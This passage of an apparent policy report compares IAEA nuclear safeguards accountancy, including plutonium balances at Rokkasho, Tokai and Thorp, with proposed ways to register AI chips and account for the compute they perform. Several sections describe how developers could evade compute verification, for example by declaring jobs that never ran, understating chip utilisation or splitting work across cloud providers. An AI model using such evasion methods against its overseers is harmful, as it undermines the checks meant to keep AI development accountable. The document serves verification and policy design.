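The list becomes harder to keep current once chips leave the factory. A chip may go to a company that builds servers, then to a distributor, then to a cloud company, which may lease it or sell it on. Each buyer and seller would have to report the transfer. For nuclear exports, according to the IAEA's glossary, the NPT bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards there. The next owner is therefore already subject to inspection when the shipment arrives, while a company that buys AI chips usually has no inspector.

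Inspectors can check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server that sent the message, and probably nearer, since light travels about a third slower in optical fibre. Timings from several servers narrow the area down. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can cause the same delay as distance. Inspectors can use this method to tell whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai, but they can hardly tell whether it is in Singapore or in one of the Malaysian data centres a few dozen kilometres away.

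Failed chips must also come off the list. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault required a new chip, which is certainly too pessimistic, about 9 percent of the chips would need replacing each year. A site with 100,000 chips would then write off 25 a day, or 9,000 a year, which is nearly as many as a developer needs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. An inspectorate would have to make sure that these chips were really scrap. The IAEA keeps nuclear waste on its books until it agrees that nobody can practicably recover the material. A chip registry could similarly remove a chip only after an inspector has seen it destroyed or the manufacturer has confirmed its return.

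Seals would not help much in a working data centre, because technicians open racks all the time to replace parts. They are better suited to items left in storage, such as a cylinder of uranium, which can sit for years, or a box of spare chips. For chips in use, the nearest equivalent would be regular digitally signed replies from each chip. The inspectorate would need a rule for chips that stop responding, because at a large site some would do so every day for innocent reasons.

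### How many checks it takes

The sampling formula suggests that random checks work well at a single site. If a company lists 100,000 chips in one data centre and 1,000 are missing, an inspector who checks 300 of the listed serial numbers at random will probably discover that some are missing. Random checks work less well for a worldwide list, because even a large diversion is a tiny share of the total. The table gives the number of random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. About 800 H100s running for a year reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

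| Chips on the list | False entries | Share of the list | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% | 370 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 800 | 0.008% | 37,000 |

Even 37,000 checks is only about 50% more than the number of seals the IAEA checks in a year. If chips can be checked remotely, software could query every chip daily, which would make sampling unnecessary.

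However, the figures assume that inspectors choose each chip independently from the whole list, when in practice they would choose buildings to visit. If the chips are spread evenly over 500 data centres and all the false entries are listed at one, a team that visits 30 sites at random has a 6 percent chance of visiting the right one, no matter how many serial numbers it reads at each. Sampling from the list can also find only false entries, so inspectors need other methods to find chips that nobody listed.

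### How many chips there are, and where

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, with Nvidia by far the largest supplier. It also found that the total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that pace continued through 2026, the world would now have the equivalent of about 50 million H100s. The number of physical chips is smaller, because a newer chip does the work of several H100s. These estimates are based on sales, so they include chips that have since broken down.

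Who holds the chips is less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that 75 percent of the computing power in its data was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, and that companies owned about 80 percent. But the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and undisclosed clusters are the least likely to be included. If the shares are roughly right, an agreement between the US and Chinese governments could cover about 90 percent of the computing power.

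Chips are discrete, so a chip inspectorate could count them without the measurement errors the IAEA faces with tonnes of powder or gas. But there are millions of chips, and the factories have already shipped them to buyers who had no duty to report where they went. The IAEA's opening report covers one country's material, usually held by a few operators under licence. An opening report on chips would have to cover years of past sales, including resales the maker never heard about.

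China is also making its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. An American export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, compared with Nvidia's millions. A registry built on Nvidia's and TSMC's records would miss all of Huawei's chips, which matters more than their small share of the total. Only the Chinese government could open the factories that make them to inspectors.

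### Smuggling

American export controls are the best test so far of whether anyone can keep track of AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced chips to China. It has relied mostly on licences, sellers' checks on their customers and a small number of officials who visit buyers abroad.

Restricted chips have reached China despite US export controls. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had entered the country in the three months after Washington tightened its rules that spring. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, whereas the IAEA knew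 Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to within about 2 percent on the day it lost access.

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to a June 2026 report in Chinese by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, a price derived from the MIRI draft agreement's figures. This is more than half of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for a whole year. Such cases give a minimum for the flow because they include only what investigators found, though the charges may not all be proven.

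Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). If the supply chain is to blame, the advantage of having very few chip makers ends soon after the chips leave the factory. Nvidia is the company best placed to know where its chips are, but some have still gone where they should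 not.

In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips have not been moved, so a registry could list the correct serial number, owner and address for each without showing who was using it. The registry would also need to record large customers.

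### American law on location checks

Congress is considering whether to make exporters keep track of chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to be able to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and its options include audits at the buyer's premises, statements from companies and automatic location signals.

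Chip makers have given different accounts of whether this can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Three technology firms have written to Congress in support of the bill, but they develop location tracking and would profit from it. Foster's account is more believable, at least for chips that are online, because the physics of the timing check is simple.

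The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing the chip provisions, and observers expected a final text in December. For now, American law does not require location checks on exported chips.

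Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill's audits are "periodic" and optional. Rehman wants random visits at short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. The IAEA makes some of its nuclear inspections at short notice for the same reason. The bill also has a narrower purpose than safeguards. It would cover chips that go abroad but not those that stay in the United States, where most of the known computing power is. Only the US government would learn anything from it, and only about its own country's exports.

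### Gathering the chips together

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find the world's AI chips, move them into monitored centres and track every new one from the factory. Outside those centres, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

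The limit fits the draft's other thresholds fairly well. Sixteen H100s, at the speed they achieve in practice, need 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level above which the draft would require approval and monitoring, so someone with one permitted cluster could cross that threshold unnoticed. The same cluster would need about five years to reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, though several clusters working together would be faster.

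Scher and colleagues would find the chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, inspections on demand and intelligence agencies. The IAEA begins with what a country declares, but Scher and colleagues assume that declarations will be incomplete, which is sensible because millions of chips were sold before anyone kept a register. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the centres. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might allow fewer visits and let the centres do a wider range of work.

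Gathering chips in a few places would solve several of the problems above. Inspectors who are always present don't need seals, and they would see failed chips being removed. A false address is also hard to maintain when chips can legally be kept only in guarded buildings. But relying on a handful of permanent sites makes the whole system depend on the host government's cooperation. Iran's uranium was in a small number of well-known places, and the agency lost track of it within days of the first attack. A country that expelled the inspectors from a chip centre would keep the chips and could use them immediately.

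Under the plan, a university department with a few servers could exceed the limit and would then have to hand them over or work in a monitored centre. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry, might expose sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

Krawec reaches a similar conclusion about a far more modest idea. She looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries, and rated them by technical difficulty, the institutions they need, political support and how soon they could start. The equivalent of the physical inventory listing would be a confidential "hardware inventory report" in which a developer or data-centre operator lists its chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec calls the idea sound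 but rates its overall feasibility as low, because it needs a central body with the power to make companies report, and none exists.

Companies already know which chips they own, since they insure them and write down their value every year, and the technology to identify a chip remotely exists. But unlike the IAEA, a chip inspectorate has no treaty that obliges countries to declare their stocks and let inspectors in. A national government could make companies report to it without a treaty, as the Chip Security Act would do for some exports, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the totals.

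Krawec thinks a public database has the best prospects of the three tools she discusses in detail. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities twice a day, and analysts discard irrelevant items and correct the labels. An independent group could build a similar database for AI, including hardware shipping records, without anyone's permission. Most chip sales and transfers leave no public trace, so the database could not provide an inventory, but it could show that a company's declared total was too low, for instance if the company had announced a data centre with more chips than it reported.

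## Closing the balance in a plutonium plant

Inspectors can count cans of plutonium in a store, but they find little to count in a reprocessing plant once work begins. Machines chop up the spent fuel, hot nitric acid dissolves it, and the solution runs through pipes, columns and tanks until the plutonium leaves the plant as powder. Factories that make this powder into reactor fuel pose a similar problem, because some of the powder sticks to the equipment. At these plants, which the IAEA calls bulk-handling facilities, inspectors have to measure the material, and every measurement has an error.

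### The balance equation

A bulk-handling plant has material balance areas like any other nuclear site. The time between two full inventories is the balance period, normally a year. At the end of it, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The book inventory is the opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments, which include waste as well as product. Staff measure the closing inventory.

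Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 390. The books then show 60 kilograms. If the staff find 57, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms. Sometimes the staff find more than the books show, and the MUF is negative.

Whether a MUF of 3 kilograms matters depends on how precise the measurements are. Suppose the standard error is 0.5 percent for receipts and shipments and 1 percent for each inventory. That comes to 2.00 kilograms for receipts, 1.95 for shipments, and 0.50 and 0.57 for the two inventories. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.9 kilograms. An honest operator would therefore often report a MUF of 3 kilograms, as would one who had taken 3 kilograms.

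In a store of sealed items, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure means somebody has made a mistake or an item is missing. At a bulk-handling plant, however, a MUF of exactly zero every year would look odd.

### The smallest loss that inspectors can detect

Inspectors need a rule for when a shortfall is large enough to raise an alarm. In the 1970s the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate of no more than 5 percent.

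If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing is missing, the MUF scatters around zero with some standard deviation *s*. Only 5 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so an alarm set at 1.645*s* gives 5 percent false alarms. If someone has removed an amount *E*, the MUF scatters around *E* instead. For the MUF to exceed the alarm level 95 percent of the time, *E* has to be 1.645*s* above that level. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29*s*.

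At a large plant, most of the error comes from measuring what passes through, so *s* is roughly the relative measurement error σ multiplied by the throughput *A*:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

In the example above, the alarm level is 4.8 kilograms and *E* is 9.5 kilograms, slightly more than one significant quantity (SQ) of plutonium. A factory of that size almost meets the IAEA's goal, but because *E* grows in proportion to throughput, a factory ten times as large would miss it by a factor of ten or more.

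The IAEA publishes the relative error it expects when an operator closes a balance. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and still uses them. The table shows how much material each kind of plant or store can handle in a balance period before *E* exceeds one SQ.

| Type of plant or store | Expected error | Amount at which *E* equals one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 243 kg of plutonium |
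| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg of plutonium |
| Scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |
| Low enriched uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7.6 tonnes of uranium-235 |

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. That output was only a little over the limit in the table. Commercial plants are more than 20 times as large.

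### Rokkasho's 246 kilograms

Japan's Rokkasho plant can in principle reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that, with a 1 percent error and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss there would be 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. Lyman (2005) repeated the estimate in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and argued that little had improved.

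Miller's figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Takubo and von Hippel (2023) report in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* that Japan's electricity companies expect 6.6 tonnes at full capacity. At that throughput, *E* is 217 kilograms, or 27 SQs. Detecting one SQ in a yearly balance would require a total error below 0.04 percent.

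Losses smaller than *E* can also set off an alarm, but at Rokkasho, taking 8 kilograms would raise the chance of one only from 5 percent to just over 6 percent. This is because, with a throughput of 6.6 tonnes, the standard error is 66 kilograms and the alarm level is 109 kilograms.

Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as airports have done since the September 2001 attacks. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that operators who get too many alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Lowering the alarm threshold would also achieve little at a plant this large. Even if inspectors raised an alarm whenever the MUF was above zero, which would give an honest operator a false alarm every other year, they would catch the loss of 8 kilograms only 55 percent of the time.

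Shirley Johnson, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, gave a smaller figure for the plant in 2009. She wrote that a 1 percent uncertainty amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten SQs. This is consistent with Miller, because 80 kilograms is one standard error at a throughput of 8 tonnes, and multiplying it by 3.29 gives 263 kilograms.

The IAEA once had a formal target called the accountancy verification goal, which was based on *E* and set for each plant according to what its instruments could detect. The agency had dropped the term from its criteria by 1991. Some observers thought this tightened standards, while Lyman suggested that it might also hide how poor the results were.

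### Tokai and Thorp

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan, opened in 1988. Its operator, PNC, soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was collecting in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. PNC and specialists from Los Alamos National Laboratory built a system to measure the powder in place, but its error was about 15 percent. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms. A 15 percent error on that amount is just over 10 kilograms, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurement couldn't rule out the loss of an SQ.

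The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and remove the powder. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. The announcement came more than two years after the discrepancy became public, whereas the detection goal was one month. The remaining MUF could still have exceeded one SQ.

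Powder left in equipment was also a problem at Cadarache in France. When a fuel plant there closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kilograms of plutonium in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kilograms.

Tokai also had a reprocessing plant, which started up in 1977. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the spent fuel was supposed to contain. The difference was about 25 SQs, or nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. It was technically a shipper-receiver difference, not a MUF, because the starting figure was a calculation of how much plutonium the reactors had made.

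A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms. It said that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 12 kilograms were stuck to the fuel's metal cladding, and 29 kilograms had decayed into americium. This decay is a small exception to the rule that plutonium is conserved, since half of the isotope plutonium-241 decays every 14 years. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amounts in waste and cladding so precisely. The remaining 59 kilograms also still came to seven SQs. But Ehinger and Johnson report that past data from the plant contained errors specific to each type of reactor, so part of the gap is more likely to have an innocent explanation.

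The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England lost track of a large quantity of plutonium. In 2004 a feed pipe to one of its two accountancy tanks, where staff measure the incoming solution, began to leak. Over the following months, 83.4 cubic metres of solution containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium, or 24 SQs, escaped inside the plant. Several safety indicators were faulty. The operator's safeguards staff noticed an unusual shipper-receiver difference in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the company confirmed the leak a month later.

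Thorp is especially awkward for defenders of accountancy because British Nuclear Fuels, which ran it, and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had jointly announced in 2001 that "near real time" accountancy was fully operational there. After the leak, the company wrote in its own review that its accountancy system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. Euratom had access to the plant's data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that it noticed the leak any earlier. Accountancy did eventually reveal the leak, which the safety instruments had missed, but far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

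Nobody has shown that a country diverted plutonium from any of these plants. But the IAEA's system is supposed to provide evidence that none was diverted, and at Tokai it took years to come close to doing so.

### More accurate measurements and shorter balances

Miller accepted that inspectors could do better if operators reduced the overall measurement error, measured plutonium in waste more accurately or closed the balance every week. The IAEA's expected error for reprocessing was 1 percent in both 1990 and 2001, and Lyman took this as a sign that measurement had hardly improved. This argument is weak because the agency bases that figure on experience from the 1970s and keeps separate, regularly updated target values for individual measurements.

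Even so, better instruments cannot close a gap this large. In 2006 Johnson considered an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent at Rokkasho and concluded that the system would still be far from detecting one SQ. At 0.7 percent and 6.6 tonnes, *E* is 152 kilograms. Waste is even harder to measure, because neutron counters work well on pure plutonium but poorly on dirty mixtures. Their error was 10 to 50 percent for badly contaminated scrap at Tokai.

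Shorter balance periods help more, because less plutonium passes through the plant in each one. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator therefore keeps a running inventory and closes the balance every few days or weeks. The table assumes that Rokkasho runs at full capacity for 200 days a year, processing 33 kilograms of plutonium a day, with a 1 percent error.

| Balance period | Plutonium processed | *E* | SQs |
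|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6,600 kg | 217 kg | 27 |
| 30 days | 990 kg | 33 kg | 4 |
| 10 days | 330 kg | 11 kg | 1.4 |
| 7 days | 231 kg | 7.6 kg | 0.95 |

Miller likewise found that weekly inventories would be frequent enough to detect the sudden loss of one SQ. However, a full inventory at a large plant takes about a week, so the operator must estimate the plutonium inside while the plant is running. The error in that estimate matters more as the periods get shorter. At Rokkasho, a network of neutron detectors measures the plutonium in the area that produces the powder, with an error of about 6 percent. If that area held 50 kilograms at both the start and the end of a ten-day period, and the two errors were independent, *E* would rise from 11 to about 18 kilograms.

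Frequent balances also produce more false alarms. With 20 balances a year and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each, inspectors should expect an average of one false alarm a year.

A diverter could take 400 grams in every ten-day period, too little for any single balance to reveal, and have 8 kilograms after 20 periods. Adding up the balances helps with random errors, which partly cancel out, but the error from a tank that always reads slightly high accumulates.

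### Watching the process at Rokkasho

Specialists from the US national laboratories, several of whom had worked on the IAEA's Rokkasho project, agreed that accountancy alone cannot meet the agency's goal at a large plant. Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007) explain in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* that the goal seemed unattainable even with a balance every 30 days. The IAEA therefore planned a balance every seven to ten days and added measures that don't depend on it.

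The most important of these is solution monitoring. Instruments track the liquid level in 92 tanks by blowing air through tubes that end at different depths and measuring the pressure. When solution leaves one tank, the same amount should arrive in the next. Someone diverting plutonium would have to falsify the readings of several tanks so that they still agreed. Ehinger and Johnson make this argument about Karlsruhe, where inspectors copied readings from 25 tanks by hand.

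Inspectors also watched the operator calibrate the most important tanks before the plant handled any plutonium. Testing showed that sheaths around the tubes in the main input tank trapped air bubbles and distorted the pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, at great cost. If the sheaths had stayed, the measurement of every batch of fuel would have had the same error, which averaging could not have removed.

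The IAEA's system at Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring devices and about 70 cameras. An automatic system takes samples from the tanks and sends them to an on-site laboratory. For waste, detectors count neutrons from curium, which is easier to detect than plutonium. Inspectors then multiply the amount of curium by the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel to estimate the plutonium.

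Durst and colleagues list the weak points. Laboratory results were still slow to arrive, and inspectors had to process much of the data by hand because the automatic analysis was unfinished. The curium method assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout the process, which may not be true. The IAEA also had to keep inspectors at the plant at all times.

Kuperman and colleagues object that cameras and seals cannot cover the maze of pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant, and that the IAEA compromised its independence by sharing the laboratory with the operator. Durst and colleagues say instead that the IAEA shares the laboratory with Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, which supports the national inspectorate. That is better than sharing with the operator, but inspectors who suspected the Japanese government would still have reason to worry.

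The team that designed the system called "open and full cooperation" among the IAEA, the government and the operator the most important factor in its success. Lyman replies that safeguards matter most where a government does not cooperate. His objection is strong because so many of the added measures rely on the operator's data or equipment. Ehinger and Johnson also came to recommend separate instruments for each party wherever there is room.

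Kuperman and colleagues write that the IAEA admits it cannot meet its detection goals at Rokkasho, but their evidence is what Johnson said and wrote as a former official. Lyman found no report on the plant's safeguards that claimed the goals could be met. Ehinger and Johnson, who give the closest thing to an inside account, concede that the measurements have "inadequate sensitivity and reliability" to detect the diversion of one SQ statistically. They say that the other measures give added assurance that the plant is operating as declared. This is a more modest claim than a 95 percent chance of detection, and much harder to test.

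### Rokkasho's status in 2026

Rokkasho has never run at full capacity, so Miller's figure of 246 kilograms is still a calculation based on the plant's design. *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023) reports that construction started in 1993, with completion planned for 1997, and that tests with real spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 revealed technical problems. In August 2024 the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, announced the 27th delay, which moved completion to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. Japan's nuclear regulator had raised serious issues, including the ground model used in the earthquake-resistant design, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024).

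A 28th delay looks likely. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori prefecture, where the plant is, said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted the deadline was unchanged (Jiji Press, *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, 2026). In September the fuel-cycle policy still had no clear path forward, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

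The plant will start slowly if the operator keeps to its January 2026 plan. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives figures of 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and 3.2 tonnes in fiscal year 2030. With a 1 percent error and a single balance for each period, *E* would be about 20 kilograms in the first period and 105 kilograms in 2030, or 2.5 and 13 SQs. The IAEA would therefore have a couple of years to test its methods before these figures approached Miller's.

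### Where the count is exact

The same plant contains material that inspectors can count without any of these difficulties. Rokkasho's storage pond can hold 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel in separate assemblies, and twelve overhead cameras cover it. About two assemblies from a common type of reactor contain one SQ of plutonium. Inspectors can tell by counting whether two are missing, and the count is just as accurate when the pond is full. They can no longer count items this way once the fuel reaches the shears, until workers put the finished powder into containers.

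Counting assemblies exactly does not give an exact amount of plutonium, because the amount in each assembly is only calculated until someone dissolves the assembly. The 206 kilograms at Tokai arose this way. This uncertainty matters less to a safeguards inspector while the assemblies are intact, since nobody can use the plutonium without first removing an assembly.

Most nuclear sites have only items to count. Kuperman and colleagues found about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium fuel plants operating worldwide in the early 2010s, some in nuclear-armed countries, whereas the IAEA now has more than 1,300 sites under safeguards. They conclude that countries should not build more such plants until inspectors can meet the detection goal. Others might accept a plant with good process monitoring in a country that has little reason to cheat. Material accountancy sets a high standard for fuel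 assemblies and a much lower one for plutonium in solution or powder. AI chips can be counted like fuel assemblies, but the computation done on them has to be measured, and the formula for *E* applies to it too.

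## Closing the balance in a data centre

The chips in a data centre are a stock, and the computation they do is a flow. An inspector who misses a visit can count the chips a month later and lose little information. But nobody can measure a chip-day once the day has passed, whether the chip trained a model or sat idle.

Nuclear plants also have flows, but these leave material behind. Suppose the operator of an enrichment plant keeps inspectors out for three months, makes a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent and takes it away. When the inspectors return, they can weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and find that 0.90 of the original 1.55 kilograms of uranium-235 is missing.

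Inspectors returning to a data centre after three months would find the same chips with the same serial numbers. The electricity would have left as heat, and the developer might have copied the new weights elsewhere and deleted the originals. Only records would remain. One of the better ones is the utility's electricity meter, which keeps a running total. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, or 216 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 gigawatt-hours. To detect that run from the meter readings, an inspector would have to know, to within about 3 percent, how much electricity the declared work should have used.

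### The compute balance

An inspectorate could still write an equation like the one for material unaccounted for:

capacity × time = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

The simplest unit is the chip-day. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days. If the operator can show that 7.2 million went to declared work and 1.6 million were idle, 200,000 are unexplained. At the speed an H100 achieves in practice, that is enough for 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

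Under the scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a data centre's operator would have to keep a registry of what its chips did, let inspectors check it, and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. To rule out 10²⁵ FLOP of unverified computation, which takes about 290,000 chip-days, a site with 100,000 chips would have to account for nearly 97 percent of its chip time over 90 days. The figure is 68 percent for 10,000 chips and 99.7 percent for a million.

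This equation is a weaker check than the one for plutonium. At a fuel factory, staff measure the closing inventory, and the result can differ from the books. A data centre has no closing inventory of computation to measure, so its operator can log every chip-hour as a job or idle time and get a remainder of zero whether or not the log is true. Inspectors learn something from the balance only if they measure its terms independently of the log.

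Idle time is also hard to define. An H100 that trains a model all day typically achieves about 40 percent of its peak speed, because it often has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. A count of chip-days would record it as fully used, although it had the capacity for 60 percent of its peak operations to spare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can range from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An inspector who knows only that a chip was busy therefore knows very little about how much it computed.

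### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues took the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and adapted it for AI. They divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors check that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

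The compute balance helps with the third of these, the search for undeclared work at declared sites. It isn't enough alone, because an operator could declare a large job that never ran and use the time for something else. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would choose whichever task inspectors perform worst, so the whole system is roughly as reliable as its weakest part. Because a cheat could also combine small violations of different kinds, they suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each part.

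Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies would declare their large clusters and what they used them for, including the weights, data and code. To keep rivals from stealing this material, inspectors would test it on secured computers that release little more than a verdict. The scheme is limited to work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and Baker and colleagues expect smaller jobs to fall within the sensors' margin of error.

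In an appendix, they explain why they would count compute rather than another resource AI developers need. They compare resources by degree of specialisation and physical size. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. Researchers can work on other things, and some data centres use hardly any cooling water. Electricity needs large power plants, but it has many other uses and is hard to trace to each user. High-end AI chips are both fairly specialised and bulky, so inspectors can follow them without intruding on as much unrelated activity. This makes compute the best available choice, though not necessarily an easy one to measure.

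### What the operator's records can show

Cloud companies already keep billing records of which customer used which chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits based on these records. For each customer, the company multiplies the chips' peak speed by their utilisation, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. It then adds up the jobs and compares them with the total chip-hours billed. If utilisation was not measured, the company uses a standard assumption or estimates the work from power consumption.

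Because these audits are fairly intrusive, the proposal would limit them to heavy users in high-risk places. Cloud companies would also need to share information, because a customer can divide a job among several of them.

Such audits would catch a customer who misleads a cloud company. They would be less effective against a cloud company that misleads the inspectorate, or a developer that owns its data centre and sends no bills. Inspectors need their own measurements for those cases.

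### Three ways to account for compute with sensors

Baker and colleagues devote another appendix to sensors outside the chip, such as power meters. They describe three methods that each compare the chips' total use with the use that declared work can account for.

In the simplest method, inspectors count active chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. They calculate the chip-hours it should have taken as follows:

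chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run takes 290,000 H100 chip-days, and at 50 percent it takes 230,000. If the developer achieved 40 percent but the inspectors assume 50, the developer, though honest, will have to explain 60,000 chip-days that the run really used. If the inspectors assume 40 percent but the developer secretly achieved 50, the developer has about 60,000 chip-days to spare, enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

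Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume high utilisation, so that a developer gains nothing by being more efficient than it admits. To protect honest developers, they suggest that inspectors assume the best utilisation achievable in practice and help less efficient companies reach it. That would mean giving technical assistance to a rival, but they note that developers already commonly reach about 50 percent utilisation in training, so the possible gain is limited.

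The second method estimates the number of operations from electricity use. Inspectors multiply the energy consumed by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, so this estimate includes those operations twice, while the usual formula for training compute counts them once. Inspectors would therefore need to cap the repetition, which would make some training less efficient. The method suits inference better, because answering users involves no such repetition by default.

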